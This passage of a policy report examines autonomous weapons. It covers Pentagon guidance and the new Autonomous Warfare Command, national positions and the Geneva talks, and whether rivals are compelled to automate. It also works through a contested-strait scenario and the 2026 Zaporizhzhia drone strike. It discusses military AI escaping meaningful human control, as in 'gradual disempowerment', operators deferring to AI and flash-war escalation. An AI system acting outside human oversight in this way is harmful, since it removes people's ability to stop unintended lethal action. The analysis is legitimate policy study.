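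Similarly, Pentagon AI projects do not always follow the department's guidance on responsible AI. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) covers an October report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The GAO questioned ten officials about ten AI projects, some of which identify targets. Four said their project's requirements did not match the guidance, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system once it was in use.

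The division that helps teach the guidance had permission to hire ten people in 2023. In February 2026 it had three, and the GAO thought it was unlikely to get more.

Ten projects out of more than 300 are too few to show how common the problem is, and some were at an early stage. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, also stressed that the guidance was a non-binding memo. However, the 2023 directive separately requires weapons to be consistent with the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which include being able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. If nobody monitors a weapon after delivery, the need to switch it off may go unnoticed.

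### Autonomous Warfare Command

The Pentagon has worked harder to acquire autonomous systems than to write rules for them. On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, to speed up the adoption of drones and robots across the armed forces. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth wants to link buyers, engineers and combat units so that they can adapt equipment quickly. He assigned a team called Project Agincourt to prepare the command.

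*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a 30 November memo that calls for Hegseth's department to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and for the command to begin work by 1 October 2027. According to the memo, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has if Congress has not passed the necessary legislation.

The president can create a combatant command under existing law if he notifies Congress within 60 days, according to the National Law Review, though the Senate must confirm the commander. Special powers over budgets and purchasing may require a new law. The Senate committee's draft would create a similar command with more limited purchasing powers, but as of October the House had not adopted it.

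The command does not itself remove anyone from the loop. The word "autonomous" in its name covers many machines that a person steers by radio, and its mission, as Vincent quotes it, concerns cost and scale, not who approves an attack. But its staff will have a strong incentive to field systems quickly. The Army's orders under the same project, for example, call for faster delivery of "autonomous fires" by fiscal 2028. Any conflict with the senior review would then be a dispute over schedules. Hegseth treated slow approval as a risk in his September memo on counter-drone weapons, which suggests he would side with faster fielding.

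### What other governments have said

Other governments disagree about whether a new international rule is needed and what it should forbid. In April 2018 Chinese diplomats in Geneva supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. A Chinese position paper that month defined such weapons very narrowly, as lethal and indiscriminate systems that act without human intervention from start to finish, cannot be stopped once started, and learn in ways that go beyond what people expect. Under that definition, the ban would not cover a weapon that people could switch off.

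Russia has long argued that the existing law of war is sufficient. In 2023 it voted against the UN General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons, which mainly asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views. Israel, which also regards existing law as sufficient, abstained, as did China.

Britain voted in favour. Its 2022 policy on military AI rejects weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement appropriate to the context, but British governments have also doubted the need for a treaty. The British and American positions are similar, and both depend on the word "appropriate", which an official has to interpret for each weapon.

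Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, has spoken more about particular weapons than about principles. In his accounts of the automated gun turret and the interceptor drone, an operator confirms the shot or selects the target. He was describing how those products worked in 2026, not promising to keep them that way.

The Chinese, Russian, Israeli and British statements are several years old, and some of those governments may have changed their positions since. The statements still suggest why agreement is difficult. A treaty that banned only the weapons China described would permit nearly every weapon in this report, and one that required a person to approve each attack would outlaw the automatic modes that many states use to protect their ships.

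### The Geneva conference

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. Its members held their seventh review conference in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026, and early on 21 November they agreed on a two-year process.

A group of government experts now has a mandate to develop an international instrument and recommend what legal force it should have. The instrument could become a binding protocol to the convention or something weaker. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument was "still open", according to Anews.

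Many had wanted the conference to agree to start negotiations. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had asked states to conclude a binding treaty by the end of 2026. In October, 163 states, more than four-fifths of the UN's members, had supported a resolution in a General Assembly committee that called for negotiations. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that the conference had not agreed to start them.

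Members of the convention decide by consensus, so a few objectors can block what a large majority wants. Neither Nakamitsu nor the Red Cross named the states that had held out. Russia is a likely candidate based on the 2023 voting record, but that vote is old.

The Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably or target people directly, and to restrict the rest. This partly overlaps with American practice, since the American exemption for defensive weapons also covers only those that target equipment. Phalanx and Patriot could therefore probably continue under either set of rules, with some added restrictions. The main disagreement is over weapons that target people, which the Red Cross would ban and the Pentagon would send to three officials for approval.

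### Have the rules led practice or followed it?

Official rules for defensive weapons followed existing practice. The US Navy first fitted Phalanx to a carrier 32 years before the Pentagon wrote its 2012 directive, and Patriot crews had also used automatic mode in war by then. The directive's exemption for time-critical and saturation attacks officially approved a way of operating that engineers and crews had settled on long before.

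The Pentagon was early in writing a procedure for weapons that go out and find targets. In 2019, outsiders still knew of no weapon that had needed it. But an early procedure does not necessarily restrain anyone. If the Pentagon had refused a weapon or made a developer redesign one, that would be good evidence of restraint, though no such case is public.

In 2026 official policy moved towards more autonomy, ahead of declared practice. The targeting doctrine prepares officers for completely autonomous systems, while the Pentagon says its AI does not select targets. The new command has a starting date, but the directive that should govern its weapons is overdue for revision. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* quotes Hegseth's complaint at the announcement that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it". He was arguing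 for buying weapons faster, but the complaint also applies to the rules.

International law is further behind. The Harpy could find and attack radars on its own in the late 1980s, but the expert group in Geneva has until late 2028 to propose an instrument, which may not be legally binding.

An order can still quickly change what crews do. In 2003, the US Air Force stopped Patriot batteries from firing on their own authority, but only after Patriot had shot down two friendly aircraft.

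## Would one state's autonomous forces compel its rivals to follow?

The idea that adversaries' progress could force the United States to adopt fully autonomous weapons predates the Pentagon's 2026 targeting doctrine by at least ten years. In March 2016 Bob Work, then US deputy defense secretary, said the United States would let machines make lethal decisions only where events move faster than people can react, such as in cyber and electronic warfare. But he added that a competitor might be "more willing to delegate authority to machines than we are", and that the United States would then have to decide how to compete. Altmann and Sauer, who both belong to a group that wants arms control for military robots, quote him in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017) as a sign that self-restraint may not last.

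The Cipher Brief's opinion article *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed* argues that human review can become a "structural disadvantage" if an enemy lets machines run the whole cycle from observing to acting. The article applies this only to decisions where speed determines the outcome.

### The premises

To compel a state to follow, a rival's autonomy must leave it no acceptable alternative. For that, four things have to be true:

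1. Autonomous forces have a large military advantage over forces that people control.
2. A state cannot make up for that advantage by other means.
3. Its leaders recognise the advantage in time to respond.
4. Losing would cost more than the errors that autonomy brings.

| Premise | What happens if it is false |
|---|---|
| Large advantage | The state can keep people in control and lose little by it |
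| No other remedy | It responds with something else, such as decoys or better sensors |
| Recognised in time | It loses before it can follow, or follows a lead that does not exist |
| Losing is worse than the errors | It accepts a higher risk of defeat to avoid accidents |

Altmann and Sauer think that if a leading power deployed autonomous weapons, others would very likely do the same, mainly because it would be easy. The parts are civilian products that keep getting cheaper, and anyone can copy or steal software. This is a good argument that autonomy will spread, but it doesn't show that rivals would be compelled to follow, since a state may copy a weapon simply because it is cheap.

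### How large is the advantage?

In April 2026, ARI, an American policy group, described three advantages of military autonomy. Software can sort far more sensor data than a human staff, and it shortens the time between seeing something and acting on it. Autonomous weapons also keep working when an enemy cuts their radio links, which ARI considers the strongest argument for them. Altmann and Sauer add that a weapon without a link never waits for a distant operator and emits no radio signals that might reveal it.

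The size of the advantage depends on the task. A delay of two seconds can decide a fight between two drones, but it hardly matters in an attack on a bridge.

Speed also helps less if the decisions are bad. Work asked how the United States should respond if its competitors' "Terminators" made bad decisions but made them faster, a question repeated in the introduction to Scharre's interview with Luisa Rodriguez. The answer depends on the mistakes. A force that fires quickly at decoys will soon run out of ammunition, and one that fires at its own aircraft will lose them. ARI warns that a targeting model can give wrong answers with high confidence in a place that differs from its training data. For example, a model trained on overhead pictures of Houston would do poorly over Russia or Germany. Altmann and Sauer note that armies have their own reason to keep people involved, because the weapons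 could fire on friendly forces faster than anyone could intervene.

Spending is weak evidence that autonomous forces have an advantage. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the Pentagon had requested almost $55 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, but called American military AI "inchoate". The request shows that officials expect autonomy to provide an advantage, but they could be wrong.

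### Can a state make up for it by other means?

In a study for the US Air Force, the American research organisation RAND concluded that a single technology is seldom the main cause when deterrence fails, and that slightly better capabilities are "rarely if ever" decisive. But RAND also expected American deterrence to suffer if the United States fell behind in the wider shift in technology and doctrine. A rival's lead in one kind of autonomous drone would therefore be a poor reason to give up human control, though a simultaneous lead in sensors, drones and command software would be harder to ignore.

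Autonomous weapons also have weaknesses that an adversary can exploit. A drone that needs no radio link has to rely on its own sensors, which an adversary can deceive. ARI expects adversaries to feed autonomous weapons misleading inputs and to corrupt their training data.

Deception could become a large part of warfare. MIT SSP's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* summarises another RAND report, on how AI affects contests such as quantity against quality and hiding against finding. According to ScienceBlog's *Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, the report describes hypothetical "fog of war machines", programs that would direct swarms of decoys to confuse the enemy's sensors. A state could fully automate its decoys without automating the decision to kill, so it could respond to a rival's autonomous forces with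 more automation and still keep control over lethal force.

Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, mention a more drastic remedy that other researchers have proposed. States would deter each other from seeking dominance in AI by threatening to sabotage any rival that tried. They would then not need to match the rival, but the sabotage could itself start a war.

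### Would rivals recognise the advantage in time?

A government may not know whether its rival's weapons are autonomous. Altmann and Sauer point out that an autonomous weapon can look exactly like a remotely controlled one, and that the difference may be a checkbox on a screen. Fujimoto and Benz contrast this with the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25. The two missiles looked the same from outside, and inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads, but no instrument can measure how much authority a program has.

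A government could overlook a real advantage in a rival's autonomous forces and lose a war before it had time to respond. It could also automate to match a rival that has no advantage. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that "the other side might be doing it" can sound compelling even when the threat is only perceived, and that companies selling military AI may have exaggerated the threat. Washington and Beijing each worry that restraint would help the other, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI*. If each automates because it expects the other to, both could give up human control before either has an autonomous force that seriously threatens the other.

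*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) notes that races push developers to deploy systems before testing them properly. A state that rushed to match a rival's imaginary lead would take on the errors of poorly tested systems and gain nothing.

Two states can acquire similar weapons without responding to each other, and the phrase "arms race" can obscure this. Altmann and Sauer quote a 1985 description of an arms race by the US Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress. One side's deployment leads the other to respond, and that response leads the first side to deploy still more. Two countries that both buy drones after watching the war in Ukraine do not fit this description unless each is also reacting to the other. Tech Policy Press objects that AI is "not a race with a finish line". A state that is a year behind may still catch up, and it can learn from the leader's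 accidents.

### Would losing cost more than the errors?

A country facing invasion might accept some friendly fire to survive, but a navy in a dispute over an uninhabited reef has much less to gain from taking that risk. According to Work, whom Deveraux quotes, the Pentagon once successfully tested LOCAAS, a munition that hunted for ground targets by itself, but never fielded it because of the risk that it would attack unintended targets.

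In peacetime, the most serious error would be to start a war by accident. Suppose that *h* is the yearly chance of a war that would happen anyway, and *r* is how much autonomy reduces the chance of losing it. *L* is the cost of losing. Let *a* be the yearly chance that autonomy starts an unwanted war, and *W* the cost of that war. Autonomy is worth the risk only if

h × r × L > a × W

If *h* is 2%, *r* is 10 percentage points and the two costs are equal, autonomy is worthwhile only if it starts an unwanted war less than once in 500 years. These numbers are invented, but the benefit of autonomy is proportional to *h* whatever the other values are. Once a war has begun, *h* is 1 instead of 0.02, so the benefit is 50 times larger. Errors are then dangerous mainly because they could escalate the war, perhaps to the use of nuclear weapons.

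A rival's progress may therefore compel a state to build autonomous functions long before anything compels it to use them, and the state could have good reason to leave them switched off until fighting starts.

### Why missile defence does not prove the case

ARI cites Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot to show that lethal weapons have had autonomy for about half a century. That is fair, but these systems are not evidence that when one state adopts autonomous weapons, its rivals have to follow.

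The time a crew has to decide depends on an incoming weapon's distance and speed, not on whether a human or a computer controls it. A human pilot fired the Exocets at the Stark, and the crew would have had the same two minutes or so if a computer had fired them. A slow drone that chooses its own target might give a crew several minutes if it is alone and they detect it early.

One test of the inference is to imagine replacing the attacker's autonomous weapons with the same number of remotely controlled ones flying at the same speed. If the defenders still could not approve each shot, speed or numbers forced them to automate, and the attacker's autonomy was irrelevant. By this test, automatic missile defence is not evidence for the compulsion argument, because ships need it against missiles that people launch.

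Altmann and Sauer also separate these defences from the weapons that worry them most. They call the defences "automatic" because the systems sit on a ship, a trailer or a fixed site, fire at objects rather than people, and repeat preset actions in fairly simple surroundings. They admit that the boundary is blurred, since a system that automatically fires back at the source of incoming shells is likely to be firing at people.

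### How autonomous attackers could spread the problem

Supporters of the compulsion argument can reasonably reply that autonomy lets an attacker increase speed and numbers until much more of the battlefield resembles missile defence, where attacks can be too fast and numerous for people to approve each response. Remotely piloted drones need pilots and radio channels, which limits how many can attack at once, but autonomous drones need neither. Like other uncrewed aircraft, they can also turn more sharply than a pilot on board could survive.

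Altmann and Sauer describe a 2016 American demonstration in which 103 small Perdix drones flew as a swarm. Fighter jets have released such drones at six-tenths of the speed of sound. A drone of this size can carry a few hundred grams at most, but that is enough to damage an antenna or kill a commander. A swarm can also attack from many directions at once.

A headquarters or a column of tanks usually has minutes or hours to make decisions. If a hundred fast drones appeared from behind a hill, its air defences would have only seconds to respond, as a ship does against supersonic missiles. Scharre uses the term "battlefield singularity" for the point at which fighting becomes too fast and complex for people, and machines replace them in much of the military.

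The strength of this reply depends on how much autonomy adds to speed and numbers. It may add little against fixed targets. Cruise missiles already fly to set coordinates without a pilot, so an attacker can launch hundreds at airfields and power stations without letting software choose any targets. But a person or machine has to find each moving target, so the pressure on rivals to follow should be greatest where drones hunt vehicles and ships.

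The reply also does not show that a swarm's victims would need a swarm of their own, because the swarm might only force them to adopt automatic guns.

### Automating a task or handing over an operation

Armed forces make many kinds of decision, and an opponent's speed affects them very unequally. The times in this table are rough.

| Decision | Time usually available | What a faster opponent could force |
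|---|---|---|
| Aiming at an incoming drone | Fractions of a second | Full automation |
| Firing at it | Seconds to minutes | Automatic fire within limits that people set |
| Steering a jammed drone to its target | Seconds, with no link | Terminal guidance |
| Choosing which ships or units to attack | Minutes to days | Faster analysis, usually with time left for approval |
| Starting or ending an operation | Hours to weeks | Very little |

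A state could automate the first three and keep people in charge of the others. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) says the United States must adopt AI faster and keep it under human control. These goals conflict if they apply to the same decision, but they are compatible if the military adopts AI faster for aiming and keeps people in control of choosing targets.

ARI's proposed law makes a similar distinction. It would guarantee a person at least five seconds before an autonomous weapon used lethal force, but it would exempt time-critical defences and let commanders waive the rule. The law would slow the fastest attacks, but five seconds is probably too short for meaningful human control over them.

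An article in War Room (2026), the US Army War College's online journal, argues that people are unlikely to keep control inside systems that work at machine speed. It predicts that they will become bottlenecks and cope by approving decisions in bundles, deferring to the AI or changing settings without permission, which would leave them with an illusion of control at best. This problem is serious where a hundred machine decisions have to wait for one person, but much less so for a general who has all night to decide whether to attack in the morning.

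Even generals could lose control gradually. Fujimoto and Benz worry about "gradual disempowerment", in which military leaders keep replacing people with faster and cheaper software until operations are too complex for anyone to oversee. Each replacement might be a sensible response to a rival. But military staff could end up choosing only among plans that software has written, even though no enemy forced them to hand over the planning.

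### What happens when two automated forces meet?

Altmann and Sauer are most worried about two swarms facing each other at close range during a political crisis. Each side fears losing its swarm if it waits, so its software has to react to signs of an attack within a split second. One program could misclassify a glint of sunlight as a rocket flame and return fire against an attack that never happened, and the other swarm would then respond to a real one. The two sides can't test how their programs would interact beforehand, because neither will share its software with the other.

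Automated systems have interacted in similar ways in civilian markets. In 2011, two sellers' pricing programs reacted to each other on Amazon until an out-of-print biology textbook was priced at $23.7 million. The year before, high-speed automated trading contributed to a sudden crash in American share prices. Scharre calls the military version a "flash war". No authority can halt the forces of two rival states the way an exchange can stop a crash by suspending trading for everyone.

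The comparison has a weakness, because stock exchanges let programs trade all day, whereas armed forces in peacetime rarely let weapons attack by themselves. A flash war could begin only if governments had already allowed their machines to shoot back during a crisis. Altmann and Sauer also accept that their mechanism does not apply when one side has no autonomous weapons. A state that keeps people in control may therefore be slower in battle, but it also prevents this kind of runaway escalation, and it should weigh that benefit when deciding whether to follow its rivals.

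An accident would also be harder to explain afterwards. Fujimoto and Benz cite the researcher Meserole, who expects it to be very hard to calm a crisis once another country has mistaken an AI accident for aggression. A government can say over a hotline that it has removed an officer who made a mistake, but it may be unable to explain why a neural network fired or promise that it will not do so again.

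Autonomous weapons might also make deliberate attacks more likely. Altmann and Sauer argue that these weapons lower the political risk of using force, especially in democracies, because they keep soldiers out of danger. They add that swarms could be cheap and hard to defend against, which would reward whoever attacked first. They concede that a low price alone does not make anyone more likely to use a weapon.

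According to Fujimoto and Benz, Simmons-Edler and colleagues argued in 2024 that military AI could start arms races and undermine international stability. They recommended a ban on using autonomous weapons independently of people. If autonomy makes attacks more tempting, potential victims will need better defences, but they should choose whichever work best, autonomous or not.

Fujimoto and Benz suggest that the best form of arms control might be for each nation to insist that its *adversaries* keep human control of their forces. They reason that even a hostile officer may hesitate, as Petrov did in 1983, while a machine built to achieve military objectives may have no compassion to hold it back.

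Governments would readily support limits on their rivals' autonomous weapons, because a slower enemy is easier to beat. Persuading them to accept the same limits would be harder, especially when neither side can see how the other's software is set. Altmann and Sauer propose fitting weapons with secure recorders that log what passes between the machine and its operator. A state under suspicion would have to hand over the records. This could deter cheating in peacetime, but a country at war would have little reason to cooperate, and the evidence would arrive only after the attack.

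### What did RAND's wargame find?

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, which RAND published in 2020, used a wargame to explore how AI and autonomous systems might affect a conventional conflict. The players could set their systems to different levels of autonomy. The speed of those systems led to unintended escalation.

The players also changed the autonomy settings to show resolve. A government might likewise increase the autonomy of its forces to show that it will not back down, even though its crews still have plenty of time to decide. That political choice would be risky because the rival may not notice a change in software, or may respond by changing its own.

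RAND concluded that crewed forces may deter an enemy better than uncrewed ones. It also expected machines to be worse than people at understanding the signals governments send in a crisis, particularly attempts to de-escalate. Both are reasons for a state to keep people in at least some of its forces even if its rival does not.

RAND called the study exploratory and recommended games with other scenarios. One game can show how escalation might happen, but not how likely it is. Players' lives aren't at stake, so they may take risks they would avoid in a war. People also have to decide how the imaginary machines behave, and their assumptions can shape the result.

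CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports a series of crisis simulations from early 2023, run like a randomised trial, that tested how uncertainty about a rival great power's use of AI affected players. Different levels of AI had no observable effect on strategy, and players generally tried to combine several instruments of power.

The two results are compatible, because CSIS studied how players respond to the AI a rival might have, whereas the escalation in RAND's game came from the speed of systems that players were already using. The CSIS result is weak evidence against the claim that rivals would be compelled to follow, since it suggests that leaders may not change course just because a rival has more AI. But a government that keeps its strategy during a crisis might still buy autonomous weapons the following year.

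### A choice in a contested strait

Suppose an island state faces a larger neighbour across a strait 60 km wide. The neighbour can jam radio links over the water and has drones that find their own targets. The islanders need their ten coastal missile launchers to stop an invasion fleet. At present, a person approves every shot.

The neighbour might send 120 drones at 50 m/s or 300 at 200 m/s. For each case, the table shows the decision window and how many operators the islanders would need if all the drones arrived together. It uses the same inputs as the earlier examples, including 5 seconds for each approval.

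| Where the islanders first detect the drones | 120 drones at 50 m/s | 300 drones at 200 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 15 km away, by coastal radar | 186 s, 4 operators | 36 s, 43 operators |
| 40 km away, by sensors over the strait | 686 s, 1 operator | 161 s, 10 operators |

Detecting the drones farther away works well here because it gives operators more time. Better sensors let one operator do the work of four against the slow drones. Ten operators could keep up with the fast ones if they divided the targets without overlap and gave each target only a quick check. Finding 43 trained people for one stretch of coast would be much harder than finding ten. The islanders would also need enough interceptors.

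Decoys reduce the damage a missed drone is likely to do, though they do not give the operators more time. If 24 drones get through and the only targets are the ten real launchers, the islanders could lose them all. If they add 30 convincing dummies and the drones spread out evenly, about six will target real launchers. The islanders can then accept a few more drones getting through in exchange for checking targets more carefully.

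Building 30 more real launchers would also help, since at least 16 would survive 24 hits, but it would cost far more than building dummies. Cheap uncrewed launchers might reduce the difference in cost. ScienceBlog reports RAND's view that forces could store robots for years, much as they store missiles.

The neighbour will try to destroy the sensors over the strait. If it succeeds, the islanders will again have only 36 seconds against the fast drones and may have to rely on prior authorisation. They could close a strip of sea and air 15 km wide and allow automatic fire there until dawn. The rule might cover anything flying towards the coast below 50 metres and faster than 40 m/s. Airliners don't normally fly like that so far from a runway, but a rescue helicopter might. The coastguard would have to ground its helicopters or fit them with a signal that the guns recognise. An officer could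 still halt the firing, but probably too late to save the first aircraft that met the rule by mistake.

Stopping the invasion fleet is slower work, because a landing ship moving at 10 m/s needs 100 minutes to cross the strait, which gives people time to choose which ships to attack. A missile flying at 300 m/s takes 100 seconds to reach a ship 30 km away, and the ship moves 1 km in that time. Because of the jamming, the missile has to find the ship without outside help at the end of its flight, but it can search a small area around the point where a person expected the ship to be. The islanders therefore need missiles with terminal guidance, but a person can still choose each target.

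They could instead match the neighbour's autonomy by sending out their own swarm to attack anything that looks like a landing ship. This might be their only option if they had lost their radars and command posts, because the swarm could still find and attack ships on its own. But it might also attack ferries and fishing boats. If they launched it during the crisis before an invasion, two autonomous swarms would be flying over the same water, and a false alarm on either side could start the war.

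The islanders would do better to keep the swarm ashore until the invasion had begun. They could then restrict it to the part of the strait the fleet was crossing and make it stop after two hours. A human would authorise the attack in advance but be out of the loop once the drones were flying.

A narrower strait would make human approval harder to keep in air defence. If it were only 15 km wide, the islanders could not place sensors further forward without putting them over the neighbour's territory. They would face the 36-second window from the start, and automatic fire would be hard to avoid. The landing ships would still take 25 minutes to cross, long enough for a person to choose which to sink.

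## What have rivals done when one side automated?

States have had to respond to rivals that had faster, more numerous or more automatic weapons. Four questions help compare their responses: what triggered the change, who followed, how fast, and how much the human role shrank.

A state's reason for automating is usually the hardest thing to establish. If two navies fit automatic guns a few years apart, the second may have copied the first, or both may have feared the same missile. Dates are mostly useful for ruling out imitation, since a state cannot have copied something that it started first or that its rival was keeping secret.

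### Ship defences after the Eilat

In October 1967, Soviet-made Styx missiles sank the Eilat and killed 47 of her crew. Small boats in or near the harbour at Port Said fired the missiles, which showed other navies that a cheap boat could now destroy a large warship. Over the next four decades, rival navies fitted guns that can find, track and shoot at a missile without a gunner.

| Gun | Builder | In service from |
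|---|---|---|
| AK-630 | Soviet Union | 1976 |
| Phalanx | United States | 1980 |
| Goalkeeper | Netherlands | 1980 |
| Kashtan, which adds missiles to the guns | Soviet Union | 1989 |
| Type 730 | China | 2007 |

By most accounts, Soviet engineers began work on the AK-630 in 1963, four years before the Eilat sank and ten before the US Navy tested a prototype of Phalanx, so they were not responding to either. But their own country had built the Styx missile, and they could presumably imagine a Western equivalent.

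The Dutch Goalkeeper, which uses an American cannon, entered service in the same year as the American Phalanx, although the Dutch were American allies and had no reason to fear Phalanx.

China's gun, the Type 730, looks more like a copy. It has seven 30 mm barrels, as Goalkeeper does, and its designers may well have borrowed the layout, but that would not show that anyone forced China to automate. China had already bought Russian destroyers carrying the AK-630 around 2000, and even that purchase came 20 years after Phalanx.

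Rival navies had no need to match each other's automatic guns, such as the American Phalanx, because these guns reach only 2 to 5 km and cannot harm a ship over the horizon. An American ship could hit a Soviet ship at that distance with a missile, whether or not it had an automatic gun.

After losing the Eilat, Israel relied heavily on jamming, decoys and missile boats of its own. When its boats fought Syria's off Latakia in October 1973, none of the Syrian Styx missiles hit. Britain quickly turned to automatic guns after it lost the destroyer Sheffield, which an Argentine pilot hit with an Exocet in May 1982. That summer the new carrier Illustrious went to sea with two Phalanx guns, bought from an ally. The British were reacting to a missile that a human had fired.

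The automatic guns may still have affected rivals indirectly, by giving attackers whose missiles failed against them a reason to build faster ones. The Soviet Sunburn, which entered service in the 1980s, gets from the horizon to a ship in less than a third of the time an Exocet needs. Automating a defense can therefore leave defenders with less time to decide if attackers respond with faster missiles.

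The Soviet Union provides a rare example of an armed force giving up an automatic weapon. In the early 1980s it fitted some of its marines' tanks with Drozd, which automatically shot down incoming anti-tank weapons. It later replaced Drozd with another defence against the same threat, explosive reactive armour, whose plates blow outwards when something hits them. The Soviet military probably cared more about cost and the danger to infantry beside the tank than about human control.

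At sea, the human role fell to supervision wherever crews used the automatic setting, though they could still choose not to use it.

### Russia and Ukraine since 2022

Russia and Ukraine can copy each other much more easily than peacetime navies can, because each can examine the other's crashed drones. Both have used machine vision in drones for two years and now routinely use terminal guidance, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. Drones that choose their own targets are a more recent and much less certain development.

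| Date | What happened | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Ukraine was buying several dozen home-made AI systems | Its deputy defence minister |
| Mid-2024 | Ten Ukrainian drones allegedly found and attacked their own targets | A Ukrainian drone developer, in 2026 |
| By mid-2025 | Russia was using V2U drones with onboard target selection | Ukrainian military intelligence |
| May 2026 | Russia began testing autonomous drones over Zaporizhzhia | Ukrainian officials |
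| 6 July 2026 | One of these drones killed three civilians | Ukrainian investigators, in The New York Times |
| July 2026 | Ukraine was testing AI that selects targets in Crimea | Mykhailo Fedorov, its former defence minister |

All of these reports come from Ukrainians, who have good reason to publicise Russian weapons and to be selective about what they reveal of their own. The table may therefore show when Ukraine chose to release information rather than which side automated first.

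Even so, the dates make it unlikely that one side copied the other in some cases. The alleged Ukrainian test of 2024 became public only on 10 June 2026, after Russia's tests over Zaporizhzhia had begun, so Russia could have copied it only if it had learned of it some other way, perhaps from wreckage. Fedorov disclosed the Crimean tests after the July strike, but they may have begun before it.

Jamming is a better-documented trigger. International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* reports that the V2U compares its camera image with stored pictures of the ground to navigate. Ukrainian intelligence thinks Russia adopted this method because Ukraine's jamming had made satellite navigation unreliable. The jamming would have caused the same problem whether the jammers were automatic or controlled by humans.

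Ukraine also had trouble keeping its pilots alive. Since 2024 an elite Russian drone unit called Rubicon has hunted Ukrainian drone crews behind the front. One brigade reported losing up to 70% of its operators in a week, according to The Cipher Brief. Ukrainian frontline units were also at 50 to 60% of authorised strength. Fedorov concluded that Ukraine "needs to remove UAV operators from the battlefield", first by letting them fly from anywhere in the country and eventually through full autonomy. In this case Russia's actions did push Ukraine towards autonomy, but Russia was using drones that people largely piloted.

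Russia and Ukraine copy each other. Russia was first to use fibre-optic drones at scale, and Ukraine followed. This is one of the clearest cases of imitation in the war, and a pilot still controls these drones. Copying onboard AI is not much harder. The Nvidia Jetson Orin, the small computer in several Russian drones with onboard AI, starts at $249. Nvidia does not sell it in Russia, but resellers do (Ruberry, 2026, *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*).

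### What happened in Zaporizhzhia?

On 6 July 2026 about six small Russian drones flew towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, 14 km from the front. One killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the evidence that no pilot was guiding it. The drones had cameras but no antennas for reaching an operator, and none was transmitting. Investigators found Jetson computers in the wreckage of these drones and others of the same type. The computer in the drone that struck the city was not encrypted, so they could examine its code and stored pictures of the terrain.

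Most of this evidence would also fit a simpler drone that follows stored pictures to a fixed point, since that also needs a camera and a computer but no antenna. The code distinguishes the two, because the experts said it showed what kinds of object the drone had been trained to recognise and attack. Outsiders cannot check this. Reporters photographed the computers from two other drones, but their article did not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people.

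Accounts also differ on how much a person had decided. In Hindustan Times' version, the operators sent the drone to an area without designating a target. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* reports that they directed it to a specific petrol station, where software trained to recognise propane tanks would pick the final target. If so, the software chose only which part of the station to hit, a narrower choice than if the drone had searched a city for anything that resembled a fuel tank.

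In both versions, nobody could call the drone off once it was on its way, and it missed its target. According to The Insider, it failed to get round a building near the station and exploded there. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called these the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with an autonomous targeting system. Because the drone missed, the deaths are poor evidence that autonomous targeting works.

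Evidence for the Ukrainian test of 2024 is weaker. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) traces the claim to Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone developer. He said ten drones cut their communication links near Chasiv Yar and used onboard AI to find and attack targets, killing Russian soldiers. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed this. If the drones sent back no video, someone must have watched from elsewhere to know whom they killed, but no footage from such an observer is public.

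In 2021 a UN panel reported that forces in Libya had used the Turkish Kargu-2, a drone that can attack without a data link to its operator, against retreating troops in 2020. The panel did not establish that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone or chosen a human target by itself.

Ukraine's official position is that it does not field weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. Small Wars Journal adds that Ukraine prohibits AI in the final stage of an interception. The ban presumably covers the choice of target, since a literal ban would rule out terminal guidance, which is common in Ukraine. Fedorov's statement about Crimea is consistent with the official position only if testing a weapon against the enemy does not count as fielding it.

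In most Ukrainian attacks, a person still picks the target. In September 2026 the defence ministry said successful strikes using AI guidance had risen tenfold since January. In its tests that month, drones had to lock on to a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. The ministry said a person decides when to use the technology.

People may lose more control before the attack, when they decide which targets are real. Ukraine's Avengers software can identify up to 12,000 Russian targets a week, or about one every 50 seconds. People are supposed to validate them, but whether they can do it properly depends on how many analysts share the work.

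A Small Wars Journal article predicts that if one side fields swarms that attack without approval, others "will feel compelled to automate their own defenses". That may happen, but Ukraine's automated turrets around Kyiv are not yet an example, because they are there mainly to stop Shahed drones, most of which fly to coordinates that a person has set.

### The United States and China

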